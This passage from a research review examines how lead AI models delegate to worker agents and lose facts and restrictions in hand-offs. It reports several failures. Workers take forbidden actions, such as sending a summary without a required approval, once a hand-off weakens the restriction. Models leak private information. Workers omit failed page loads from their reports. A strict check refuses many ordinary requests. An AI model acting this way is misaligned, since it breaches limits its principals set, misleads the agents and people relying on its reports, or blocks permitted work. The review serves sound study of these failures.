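The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The lead model and its workers were always copies of the same model. Besides the books, the questions covered the ages at which Nobel laureates won, four countries' GDP growth in a given year, and the launch years of four products that won a design award. Each set had older facts, from 2014 to 2021, and newer ones, from 2025 or 2026. The table shows the share of facts the models got right, averaged over all models and sets.

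| Set-up | Older facts | Newer facts |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Single agent | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Forced delegation | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Optional delegation | 0.74 | 0.64 |

Separating older facts from newer ones helps isolate the harm done by the lead model's false beliefs. Its memory of older facts is often right, so the details it adds to a brief tend to help, but its memory of newer facts is nearly useless, and anything it adds is a guess. The single agent, which serves as a control, did almost as well on newer facts as on older ones, so the newer ones were not much harder to find online. The extra loss of accuracy under delegation must therefore have something to do with passing the work between two contexts.

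A smaller search allowance can't explain the loss. On a GDP question, the single agent could make 8 searches and open 12 pages. The lead model could call a worker 8 times, with 2 searches and 3 pages per call, so delegation allowed twice as many of each, 16 searches and 24 pages.

The effect of delegation varied widely between models. GPT-5 lost the most accuracy. On recent GDP questions, it fell from 0.89 alone to 0.43 with optional delegation and 0.35 with forced delegation. On recent books, it fell from 0.91 alone to 0.52 with optional delegation and 0.60 with forced delegation. These two sets account for more than half of the average gap between the single agent and forced delegation on newer facts. Qwen, however, did better with forced delegation than alone in six of eight comparisons and gained 25 points on recent products. Across all 32 combinations of model, set and period, forced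 delegation was worse than the single agent in 21, better in 10 and equal in one. Some of these differences could easily be due to chance, since there were only 12 questions about recent Nobel prizes.

### A book becomes a film

The questions about books listed titles without identifying them as books. Lead models often added the kind of work when they wrote a brief. When GPT-5 was forced to delegate and named the kind of work, it was right 93% of the time for older books and 6% for books from 2026.

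One question included *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5 asked its worker for the release year of the Lord Huron song of that name. The worker answered 2015, which was correct for the song but wrong for the user's question. For *The Calamity Club*, a 2026 novel by Kathryn Stockett, GPT-5 asked the worker about "the most notable film or short film" with that title. The worker found evidence of the novel in its search results three times, but it guessed 1913, and GPT-5 passed this on to the user.

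The lead model failed here mainly because it didn't detect that it lacked information about the novel, and it wrote down a guess as if it were part of the question. Ackerman's models similarly failed to account for the possibility that their information about a container might be out of date.

Thinking about the worker would still have helped, because a worker can't tell which words in a brief came from the user and which the lead model made up. The lead model could have marked its guess as a guess, or passed on the other four titles, which suggest that the list is about books. The single agent also guessed wrong sometimes, but it had the whole list in its context when the search results contradicted its guess.

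The user's question was ambiguous, so a person who knew only the song might have made the same mistake. The result on books therefore reflects how models handle an unclear request as well as how they delegate. This kind of mix-up is also unlikely to explain GPT-5's results on GDP, because specifying a country and a year leaves little ambiguity.

### A page that would not open

On one question about GDP, the lead model told a worker to get the figure from the World Bank's website. The site blocked automated access, but the worker did not report this. The lead model then sent more requests, which failed for the same reason.

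Sites refused access to single agents and workers alike. When this happened during the search for a fact, single agents still got the fact right about 73% of the time, compared with 54% under forced delegation and 52% under optional delegation. This comparison is rough because the affected facts differed between set-ups. But the gap is about twice the average gap on newer facts, so the lost information plausibly caused some of the errors.

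Here the worker failed to consider what its reader had and hadn't seen. This is the same egocentric error that a lead model makes in a brief, but in the opposite direction, from worker to lead. The worker's instructions made the error likely because they described it as a helpful assistant with search tools and didn't mention a lead model, so it had no particular reason to think anyone would act on a report of a failed page. The lead model could also have asked for such reports in its brief, just as the thermostat maker's briefs included instructions for handling missing figures.

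### Overruling a correct worker

In another case, a gpt-oss worker correctly reported that the novel *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016. The lead model wrote "Subagent is wrong" because its own answer from memory was 2022.

This looks like a failure of both kinds. The lead model relied on a faulty memory and did not consider that the worker might have looked the date up. But its instructions described the worker only as a specialist in factual questions and did not mention that it could search the web. If the worker had also been answering from memory, the lead model would have had little reason to prefer its answer, since both were the same model.

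Such cases are rare. Lead models questioned or rejected only 0.2–0.3% of the correct answers they received, so overruling can't account for much of the lost accuracy. Much more often, they sent the same task out again without comment, after 6.4% of correct answers about older facts and 8.8% of those about newer ones. Asking again may catch an error, but it also uses one of a limited number of calls.

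Misplaced confidence did more harm before any worker was involved. When delegation was optional, lead models answered 21% of the parts from memory. For *The Room on Rue Amélie*, gpt-oss gave the year as 2021 and named the wrong author. When it had to delegate, its worker found the correct year, 2018.

Models also wasted searches by rewording the previous query, a problem unrelated to judging what another model knows. For example, they followed a search for "Turkey real GDP growth 2025" with one for "2025 real GDP growth Turkey". GPT-5 did this in 19% of its consecutive searches when delegating and 8% when working alone. Dividing up the GDP question may also have been a poor choice, because one table of growth rates can cover all four countries, but each worker has to find such a table for itself. Nobody has tested whether this explains part of GPT-5's drop in accuracy.

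### Why the remedies gained little

Stojanovska and colleagues tried two changes to the instructions. In the first, they told models not to repeat equivalent searches. In tests on books, this lowered the share of repeated searches from 19.4% to 17.7% for Qwen but raised it from 4.4% to 6.6% for GPT-5.

The second required workers to report the address of every page they couldn't open. On recent GDP questions, this raised GPT-5's accuracy by 8 points to 0.51 when delegation was optional and by 9 points to 0.44 when it was forced, still far below the 0.89 it reached alone. gpt-oss's accuracy fell from 0.70 to 0.62 when delegation was optional and from 0.73 to 0.64 when it was forced. With only 30 questions, changes of this size could be due to chance.

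The gain was probably small partly because the lead model had no search tool. It could respond to the report only by writing another brief, which helps only if the model can think of a better source. Most of GPT-5's loss on GDP therefore remains unexplained.

Other simple rules would have drawbacks. A ban on adding details would have prevented the mix-up with the song, but added details can also help. When a lead model added the author's name to a request about the novel *Sebring*, the worker found the right book. If lead models had to accept whatever workers report, they would accept the workers' mistakes too. Stojanovska and colleagues did not try telling the lead model that its worker could search the web. That would have tested more directly whether lead models misjudge their workers or simply lack information about them.

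The results may not carry over to current systems, because OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Many systems also pair different models, and a worker with different training might recognise a title that the lead model doesn't.

### When delegation helps

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) points out that a general argument against delegation assumes an agent's accuracy doesn't fall as its context fills up. Under that assumption, a single agent that reads everything should do at least as well as one that delegates, because a worker's report can't contain more information about a task than the worker's own context did. If accuracy does fall, delegation improves it when a fresh worker saves more accuracy over its whole run than the hand-off loses. Stojanovska and colleagues' models had little to gain from delegating, because questions about four or five facts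 don't fill much of a context.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied when teams of agents do better than single agents. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task, both as single agents and in four kinds of team, and gave teams and single agents similar amounts of computation. The table shows average scores for single agents and for teams in which a lead model directs workers.

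| Task | Single agent | Lead model with workers | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 0.35 | 0.63 | +81% |
| Web research | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0% |
| Office tasks | 0.63 | 0.62 | −1% |
| Repairing software | 0.52 | 0.51 | −3% |
| Command-line tasks | 0.34 | 0.28 | −19% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 0.57 | 0.28 | −50% |

The financial questions were easy to divide among workers. One could read news about regulation, another could read the company's filings, and a third could look at its operations, and none needed the others' findings to start. Anthropic's research system also did much better than a single agent, and its work could be divided similarly.

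Crafting in Minecraft requires a sequence of steps. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the diorite into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one worker to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. The first two jobs were unnecessary, because looking up the recipe took no time and everyone could already see the inventory.

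Kim and colleagues also proposed a rule of thumb: extra agents stop helping once a single agent gets about 45% of a task right. It comes from a formula they fitted to their results, in which the contribution of extra agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × P

where P is how far the single agent's score lies above the average, in standard deviations. The contribution reaches zero at P = 0.17, which corresponds to a score of about 45%. But the 0.040 is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true crossing point could be well above or below 45%.

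The table also shows that the rule leaves out a lot. Single agents scored about the same on financial analysis and command-line tasks, below 45% on both, yet a lead model with workers scored 81% higher than a single agent on financial analysis and 19% lower on command-line tasks. Whether a task divides cleanly seems to matter more than how hard it is. In the 2026 journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim and colleagues call the threshold a practical selection rule, not a universal principle. It correctly predicted whether a team would help or hurt in 15 of 16 further cases, but they counted only the best of the four kinds of team in each case.

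### Testing the rule on customer service

*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, October 2026) tested the rule in simulated conversations with airline, shop and telephone customers. A lead model talked to the customer, one worker operated the database, and another advised on company policy. The team did worse than a single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and business that passed the study's basic technical checks, and about equally well in the other. The rule predicted a gain in the two combinations where the single agent scored clearly below 45%, but there the team scored 13 and 22 points lower than the single agent.

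In this study, only the database worker could see the list of available commands, so the lead model had to guess what to order. About 13% of its orders to change a record named a command that didn't exist, and the worker carried out only a quarter of all such orders exactly as written. Like the lead models that never learned their workers could search, this one failed to allow for what its worker could do because nobody had told it.

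In a small trial, Yang and Shi showed the lead model the commands, and the worker carried out 13 of 18 orders as written. They did not repeat the main experiment with this change, so it isn't clear how much of the loss it would have removed. Teams also often ran out of tokens. Without a limit, they at best matched the single agent while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

### Newer models, longer tasks

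Later coding agents show the same mixture of gains and losses. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them with and without workers. On short software repairs, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 solved 83% of tasks without workers and 59% with them. Kimi Code fell from 77% to 59%, and Codex with GPT-5.4 stayed at 71%. On the longest tasks, Claude Code rose from 7% to 21% and Codex from 21% to 25%, while Kimi Code stayed at 25%. There were only 28 long tasks, so Claude Code's gain was four tasks. *Agensh* (2026) also reports a gain on long software tasks. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent passed 19% of the tests after six hours and a group of 128 passed 29%, though the group could also do far more work in that time.

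Li and colleagues found 804 coordination problems in the runs with workers, and only 3% were incomplete briefs. Far more often, a lead model used its budget on too many workers, stopped workers early or let one agent overwrite another's finished work. In one 40-minute job, the lead model of Kimi Code started 20 workers, assumed each had a time limit of two hours, and waited for all of them, so it never got to combine or test their work. Even a perfect understanding of what the workers knew would not have helped a lead model that misjudged how much time it had.

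Worker reports are still a weak point in newer models. In *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) planted 73 contradictions in collections of legal documents, such as two different figures for the same quantity. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. When the lead model had to leave all the reading to workers, it and the workers together found both halves of a contradiction 69% of the time, compared with 50% for a single agent. But they pointed out only 13% of the contradictions, while the single agent pointed out 16%.

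The workers' reports left out much of the information they had found. When the workers had between them read both figures in a pair, their reports included both only 35% of the time. A worker who sees only one figure has no reason to find it remarkable, so omitting it isn't necessarily a failure of theory of mind. The lead model was better placed to prevent the problem, because it knew that the workers had different documents and could have asked for the figures. Teams did best, at 24%, when the lead model could read the documents itself and choose what to delegate.

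In *Delegent*, Gu and Lin (2026) found that delegation did not lower accuracy on search questions. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 663 of 694 correctly both on its own and when a much smaller Qwen model did most of the searching. Delegation cut the cost of running GPT-6.1 Sol to 41% of its cost when working alone. This excludes the cost of the Qwen model, which ran on local hardware.

Gu and Lin's system avoids several of the weaknesses in Stojanovska and colleagues' set-ups. The worker gets the original question along with its own part, so it can notice if the lead model has wrongly described a book as a film. It returns quotations and a confidence rating, and the software checks whether each quotation appears in its source. Gu and Lin tell the lead model that the worker can search the same documents and is usually right when it is confident. The lead model can also search for itself. They didn't test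 these features separately, and their lead model is much newer than GPT-5, so it is unclear which of these differences mattered.

Coding tests show that what a model delegates matters. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 29 of 50 tasks on its own, but only 22 with a very small model as the worker. It solved 30 when instructed to delegate investigation and testing but write the code itself.

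## Which requirements disappear between the user, the lead model and the worker?

A lead model may never find out what the user requires, may know it and leave it out of the brief, or may pass it on to a worker that gets it wrong. In a November 2026 test that separated these failures, even the best model missed about a third of what it needed to learn from the user. In one build out of ten, the lead model failed to pass on a technical detail it had, though the strongest models always passed it on. Restrictions are harder to preserve than facts, because a worker can read that an approval is missing and still not realise that it has to wait for the approval.

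### What the lead model never asks

In *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), models have to build AI agents for a business. A lead model interviews a user, played by another language model, who begins with a broad description and reveals details only when asked. The lead model also directs a worker that writes the code. The finished program then has to handle cases that were not used during development.

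The lead model can learn some of these details only from the user. In one of the seven tasks, the program has to flag supplier invoices that a person should check, but several kinds of fault don't appear in the sample data. In another, the program answers managers' questions about customer records, and only the user can explain how the company breaks ties.

Srivastava and colleagues listed what a builder needs to learn from the user and measured how much of it each model found out. Claude Opus 5 found out 65%, Kimi K3 60% and Claude Opus 4.8 59%. People who did the same job got 83%.

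The human average comes from only 13 attempts, with scores ranging from 33% to 100%. The participants also had about four hours and could use Claude Code with Opus 4.8, while half of Opus 5's builds took less than 50 minutes. But the way the participants worked may matter more than the time they had, because some questions only occur to a builder once the work has started. The participants typically went back to the user more than 20 times, whereas the models tended to ask their questions first and then build.

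A likely reason the models asked so little is that they didn't notice what they were missing. The step limit doesn't explain it, since they could take 40 steps and half of Opus 5's builds used 15 or fewer. The models in Ackerman's game were also weakest at noticing what they were missing.

The missing answers probably made the programs worse. When Srivastava and colleagues put all the requirements in the task description and removed the user, scores rose in all four comparisons. The score is out of 100 and counts only the worst of three builds on each test case. Opus 5 went from 45 to 63 when it had a tool for testing and improving its program, and from 56 to 63 when it didn't. Opus 4.8 gained 7 points with the tool and 20 without it. Srivastava and colleagues did not test whether these gains exceeded the normal variation between builds.

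Builds tended to score higher when the model asked about more requirements (a correlation of 0.34), but this is weaker evidence, because most of the link comes from stronger models both asking more and building better. Among models of similar strength, the correlation was between −0.15 and 0.29.

### A missing field name

The finished programs receive documents in a fixed format with three labelled fields. One of them, "file_data", contains the encoded document. The lead model's standing instructions describe this format, but the worker sees only what the lead model writes to it. If the brief doesn't name the field, the worker has to guess where the document will be.

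In one build, Opus 4.8 was the lead model for a program that checks contracts against company policy. It told the worker that requests might include "files" and that "the document text is whatever is in the input". The worker wrote code that looked for the document in fields called "content", "data" and "b64", so the program never read the contracts. It still scored 0.37 out of 1, and a lead model that sees such a program produce reports may not notice the fault. In another build of the same task, the lead model told the worker to decode the "file data", and the program scored 0.50.

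To find where such details got lost, Srivastava and colleagues compared what the lead model knew, what it wrote to the worker and what the code did. They checked the field for incoming documents and the fields that the program's replies had to contain. The lead model had to get both from the user. The table shows the number of failures in 292 builds.

| What went wrong | Field for incoming documents | Fields in the reply |
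|---|---|---|
| The lead model never found out the name | 0 | 19 |
| It knew the name but never told the worker | 29 | 0 |
| It told the worker, but the code was still wrong | 2 | 6 |

The second row is hand-off loss. In all 29 cases, the lost detail was in the lead model's standing instructions rather than something it had to ask for. A model may be more likely to pass on an answer it has just asked for, while something that has been in its context from the start can seem too obvious to mention. The difference could also come from the tasks. In the contract task, 24 of 42 builds lost the field name, compared with 1 of 42 in a task about customer calls, where the task description mentioned decoding "file_data".

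Hand-off loss affected 10% of all builds and 23% of builds in the three tasks, out of seven, that involved incoming documents. Both figures are lower bounds on how often lead models fail to pass on what a worker needs. Srivastava and colleagues counted a loss only if the field name appeared in none of the lead model's messages to a worker. If the lead model first mentioned the field after the worker had written the code, they counted a coding error instead. They also checked only field names, because a program can search for those. A lead model may also leave out a business rule or something the user said, and nobody has counted how often that happened.

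Contract-checking programs scored an average of 0.18 when the field name was lost and 0.44 when it wasn't. Losing the name can't explain the whole difference, because weaker models lost it more often and would have scored lower anyway. The two Opus 4.8 builds differed by only half as much.

Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never lost the field name in 18 builds each. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 lost it four times, Claude Sonnet 4.6 six times, Claude Haiku 4.5 seven times and gpt-oss-120b eight times. The trend across models is clear, although 18 builds without a loss are compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 15%.

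Srivastava and colleagues suspect that Opus 5 failed to pass on other information, because it scored 45 with a separate worker and 59 in Claude Code, where the agent that reads the format can also write the code. Both scores come from runs that included the instructions to test and improve the program. Without those instructions, Opus 5 scored slightly higher with the separate worker (56) than in Claude Code (52), so there is little evidence that Opus 5, the strongest model, failed to pass on anything else.

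### Facts survive better than restrictions

A field name either reaches the worker or doesn't, but a restriction can also arrive in a weaker form or separated from the fact it applies to.

*Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 36 scenarios in which one agent summarises a conversation for the next. The conversations contain facts the next agent needs, such as times and names, along with private information and rules about it, such as "do not mention the appointment". A judge model scored how well the summary preserved each fact and rule, giving a rule 1 if it was unchanged, 0.75 if paraphrased, 0.35 if weakened and 0 if omitted.

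Scores for rules averaged about 0.80 in summaries of any length. When the summary was limited to 25 words, they fell to about 0.57, while scores for facts stayed near the maximum. One would expect this if the writer keeps only what the next agent needs to do its job. For example, an agent can book a meeting without knowing that the reason for a clash is private, but it needs to know this if someone asks about the reason.

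Models also leaked more private information when the rule protecting it was vague. With a phrase such as "use discretion", GPT-5-mini revealed the information in 73% of cases, DeepSeek-R1-32B in 50% and Qwen3-32B in 38%. With an explicit restriction, all three revealed it in less than 15%. A single agent given the whole conversation, including every rule, still leaked more often than an agent given clearly stated restrictions in a hand-off, so some leaks occur because models fail to follow rules that are in their context.

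Rules get lost in other kinds of work too. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of financial rules in which 85% of the policy facts weakened when a lead model with 32 billion parameters directed workers. None weakened when one agent did all the work.

### From "must" to "maybe"

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) examines restrictions that stay in the hand-off but no longer restrict the worker. In one example, a company wants to send a summary to a vendor before a deadline, but the security team hasn't given the required approval. The hand-off mentions this but describes the approval as a formality that can be completed afterwards. The worker acknowledges that the approval is missing and sends the summary anyway.

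In each run, a reviewer with access to the full record identified the missing approval, a model wrote the hand-off, and a worker that could not see the company's policy then chose what to do. Sun and colleagues used only runs in which the reviewer had been right, and the approval stayed missing throughout, so any loss must have occurred in the hand-off or after it. They ran 1,296 of these with six model set-ups and varied how the hand-off was written. In the controls, the hand-off stated the restriction directly.

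| How the hand-off treated the restriction | Restriction weakened or lost (%) | Worker chose a forbidden action (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated it directly (controls) | 0 | 0 |
| Summarised it several times | 97 | 32 |
| Left the approval for the next agent to sort out | 77 | 61 |
| Repeatedly described the risk as low | 76 | 33 |
| Worked it into an existing plan | 65 | 29 |
| Pointed to a similar case from the past | 38 | 24 |
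| Summarised it but kept a fixed set of fields | 28 | 0 |

Leaving the approval to the next agent did the most harm. Even a responsible-sounding note that someone should check the approval later turns a named owner's duty into an optional task for the worker. A clinic's worker could miss a requirement in the same way if its brief ended with "there may be a question about the stored records, which we can look at later". The lead model has the context to interpret this as "don't touch them", but the worker doesn't.

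These rates show how damaging each way of writing is, not how often lead models write that way, because Sun and colleagues deliberately had the models produce such hand-offs. They also told the worker to trust the hand-off and not to stop because of reservations alone, which made forbidden actions more likely. In a separate comparison, a light summary weakened the restriction in 25% of runs but led to no forbidden actions. A hand-off they call normal, which passed through two summaries, weakened it in every run and led to forbidden actions in 54% of runs. The two also differed in format and wording, so length alone may not explain the difference.

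Across all conditions, including the controls, restrictions weakened in 65–70% of runs with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and in 23% with GPT-5.4 mini, though GPT-5.4 mini never went on to choose a forbidden action. In a smaller test of 68 runs per set-up, the larger GPT-5.4 weakened restrictions in 3% of runs without reasoning and 18% with it, so reasoning before writing did not reliably prevent this.

Sun and colleagues also repaired damaged hand-offs by putting back one piece of information at a time.

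| What they put back | Worker chose a forbidden action (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 81 |
| Which approval was missing | 73 |
| Who could give it | 22 |
| What the worker could do instead | 11 |
| A label telling the worker to stop | 0 |
| All four | 0 |

Telling the worker which approval was missing hardly helped, although that was the central fact. The worker needed to know what followed from it. In the clinic's case, the worker may read that "the billing system also reads the stored records" and do nothing about it, but "leave the stored records alone" is hard to misunderstand. The repairs sometimes also changed the recommended action, which probably explains part of the effect of naming an alternative.

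The worker can also make up for a bad hand-off. When Sun and colleagues gave workers the same damaged hand-offs but told them to check for any authorisation, forbidden actions fell from 85% to 2%. But the record still omitted the fact that the approval was binding, so the next agent to read it could take the forbidden action.

### Eleven agents in one company

Requirements also get lost between agents with different jobs. In *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (May 2026), Yu, Wang and colleagues simulated a company with 11 agents in six departments. Each agent can use only its own department's systems, so the agent that receives a request has to work out who can do each part and tell them what they need to know. The 300 tasks include updating staff records, handling customer complaints and approving purchases.

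The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, completed 62% of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 53% and GPT-5.4 completed 42%. On operational tasks with several stages, DeepSeek completed 78% of the stages but 50% of the whole tasks. GPT-5.4 completed 42% of the stages and 5% of the whole tasks.

Agents do much better on their own parts than on whole tasks, which Yu and colleagues take as a sign that delegation is a central problem. But some of that difference would exist even with perfect briefs, because one agent's mistake fails the whole task. Many of GPT-5.4's failures also came from getting details wrong, such as the sender, when it had to send an email or set up a meeting at the end.

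The individual cases are more convincing. Yu and colleagues describe three kinds of delegation failure, but they don't report how common each one is:

- An agent doesn't hand over the work at all. For example, an agent in human resources updates a record but never asks the colleague who arranges meetings to set one up.
- An agent hands over the work without the information it requires, such as a request to publish an article that doesn't include the text.
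- An agent hands over the work too early. One asked a tester to change a file in a branch of the code that didn't exist yet. The tester failed, and the first agent created the branch afterwards but never repeated the request.

In the third kind, a complete brief can still be useless if the lead model hasn't considered what the worker will find when it starts. For example, the agent that maintains the company's help articles often comes last in a chain, where it did worse than any other operational agent. It did considerably better when it received the request first, so much of its apparent weakness came from what other agents had or hadn't told it.

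### How often do agents withhold information?

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents a widely used classification of multi-agent failures. Its latest version covers 1,642 records of runs from seven systems, mostly with older models, and divides the failures into 14 kinds. Five of these roughly match the points where a requirement can get lost.

| Where the requirement gets lost | Kind of failure | Share of all failures (%) |
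|---|---|---|
| Nobody asks about it | Not asking for clarification | 6.8 |
| An agent knows it but doesn't pass it on | Withholding information | 0.85 |
| An agent had it but loses it | Losing the conversation history | 2.8 |
| An agent has it but doesn't follow it | Disobeying the task's requirements | 11.8 |
| An agent has it but doesn't follow it | Ignoring what another agent said | 1.9 |

Withholding information is the rarest of the 14 kinds of failure. This is compatible with the hand-off losses in Srivastava and colleagues' builds, because the first figure is a share of all failures, including common ones such as repeating a finished step (15.7%), while the second is a share of builds. The rate of withholding also depends on how a system works. Agents that share a conversation have less to withhold from each other, while a worker that sees only its brief depends on the lead model for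 everything.

The classification may also hide some losses. If a worker breaks a rule that the lead model never mentioned, a reader of the record could count this as disobeying the task's requirements. If the lead model passes on a rule as a suggestion and the worker ignores it, the case fits none of the 14 kinds well, because nobody withheld the rule and the worker didn't clearly disobey.

Cemri and colleagues suggest that some failures between agents reflect a lack of theory of mind, because agents misjudge what others need to know. That is plausible, but we can't tell from a record of a failed run whether an agent misjudged what its colleague needed to know or simply had poor instructions. Changes to how a team of software-writing agents worked together raised its success rate by 9.4 and 15.6 percentage points with the same underlying model. The model could therefore do better than its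 first results suggested, regardless of how well it judges what others know.

### Fixed fields and checks

One remedy is to give each restriction its own field in the hand-off. In Sun and colleagues' study, summaries with a fixed set of fields led to no forbidden actions, although more than a quarter of the summaries still weakened the restriction.

Wang and colleagues got a similar result with a field that lists who may see each piece of private information. With a correct list, two models leaked nothing in 48 cases each. With a wrong list, leaks returned in 44 of 48 cases, as many as with no rule. Wang and colleagues worked out the correct list themselves, so the test shows what a worker can do with a good list but not whether a lead model can write one. Chen and colleagues also point out that, in the same study, a structured format did not reliably do better than ordinary text when models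 had to fill it in.

Chen and colleagues had the lead model copy each of the user's requirements word for word and add a condition that ordinary software could check. The software then compared the final decision with this list. They tested three small models, sometimes with attackers who tampered with the messages. Without an attacker, the checked list was no better than a structured hand-off for the two models with both figures reported. For gpt-oss-20b, 11.1% of decisions broke a requirement with the checked list and 2.8% with the structured hand-off. For gemma-4-12b, the figures were 16.7% and 8.3%. These percentages imply 36 requests per set-up, so each difference is only three requests.

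The software can enforce only what is on the list, so it can't catch a requirement that the lead model overlooked or misread. Chen and colleagues later tried a stricter check of the list itself, but it refused 11% to 46% of ordinary requests, depending on the model, which would make it hard to use.

### Shared files and workers that ask

A shared file avoids the problem of choosing what to copy. Srivastava and colleagues plan to give their worker the format description as a file but haven't tested this. In Claude Code and Codex, which gave the agent writing the code direct access to such a file, Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never lost the field for incoming documents. That result is encouraging but doesn't show that a separate worker would open the file. In one of Yu and colleagues' tasks, an agent had to put database code from a shared drive into a new file. It never fetched the code and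 wrote a placeholder comment instead.

A related remedy is to repeat the user's original request every time an agent gets a new instruction. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which this reduced unauthorised actions. Repeating the request can also expose invented details like those Stojanovska and colleagues found, but it can't supply anything the user said later or never said.

Workers could also ask for clarification when a task leaves restrictions unclear, but *AM-Bench* (2026) reports that they seldom do, and that the estimated gains in compliance are limited. It therefore advises users to state before the work starts what an agent may open, change or do without approval. For example, permission to read a report doesn't necessarily include permission to open the records behind it.

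A question also helps only if someone answers it. One of Yu and colleagues' agents was asked to publish an article but wasn't given the text, and it correctly asked for it. The agent that had sent the request stopped working instead of replying, and the article was never published.
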